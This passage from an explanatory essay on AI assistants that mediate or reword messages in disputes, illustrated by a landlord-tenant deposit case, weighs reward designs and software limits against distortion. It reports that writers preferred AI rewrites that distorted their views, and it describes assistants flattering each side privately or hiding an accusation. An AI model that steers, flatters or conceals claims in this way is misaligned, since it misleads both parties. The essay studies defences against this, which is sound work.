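A dispute assistant could similarly earn a reward for civility minus a penalty for moving people's views outside a safe range. That would require records of how views change during disputes, which are much scarcer than records of what people watch, partly because someone may argue over a deposit only once in their life. The developer would also have to choose the range. If it covered only the changes that happen without an assistant, the penalty would discourage the assistant from helping the landlord take the photographs seriously. A range based on skilled human mediation would avoid that problem, but it would also permit whatever steering human mediators do.

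### Users may prefer the assistant that distorts

Companies usually train assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, which can undermine all of these methods. Writers preferred the AI paragraphs that distorted their views more, and users may reward a mediator for telling them their demands are reasonable. Röttger and colleagues expect developers to have little incentive to reduce distortion unless someone resolves the trade-off between reducing it and satisfying users.

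In a dispute, the sender usually rates the rewrite, but the recipient has to act on any false impression it creates. One remedy would be to reward rewrites that the recipient understands correctly. The landlord could say what they think the tenant is claiming and how firmly, and the tenant could mark the answer as right or wrong. A rewrite that hid the tenant's accusation of theft would then score badly, even if the tenant had liked it.

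Some providers may be able to tolerate the commercial disadvantage. With the selection method, writers still strictly preferred the AI's paragraph nearly half the time. A court or housing charity that offers an assistant to both sides could accept that rate more easily than a company selling a writing app.

### Limits that need no training

A developer can also restrict what the software allows, however the model was trained.

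| Limit | What it prevents | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed menu of interventions | New arguments, proposed sums and invented concessions | Steering through the choice of message and its timing |
| Showing the original beside the rewrite | Changes the sender has no chance to see | Changes the sender accepts without reading closely |
| The same help for both sides | An advantage from having the only assistant | Unequal benefits, or pushing both sides to the middle |

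With a fixed menu, the assistant can only send messages that people have approved in advance, such as "Could you each say what you think the other person's main point is?" Tenants' and landlords' groups could read the whole menu before anyone used it. The menu would also limit leakage, because a choice among eight messages can carry at most three bits of information, although one bit is enough to reveal which side the assistant favours. Fixed triggers would further reduce the scope for steering. For instance, the assistant could suggest a break after every third insult, whoever wrote it. For an assistant that rewrites messages, the menu could allow deleting insults but not adding words.

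Arshadi Soufiani and colleagues included a side-by-side display in their design to help preserve content, but have not yet tested the tool in a workplace. The display alone may not help much, since people in the gun-law chats rarely edited a rewording. Highlighting "stole" and asking the tenant to confirm its removal would probably help more. Showing the landlord the original would still deliver the insult, so a note such as "The sender removed an insult and kept every claim" would be better.

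Equal help can also mean that a mediator sends every message to both people and never talks to either alone. This prevents it from privately telling each of them that they are being reasonable, but also from hearing something that a frightened tenant would say only in private.

The strictest limits make an assistant less useful to the people who need it most. An assistant that can only delete insults does little for a tenant who struggles to put a complaint into words. That tenant needs an assistant that can write, and so has to depend on how well its developer trained and tested it.
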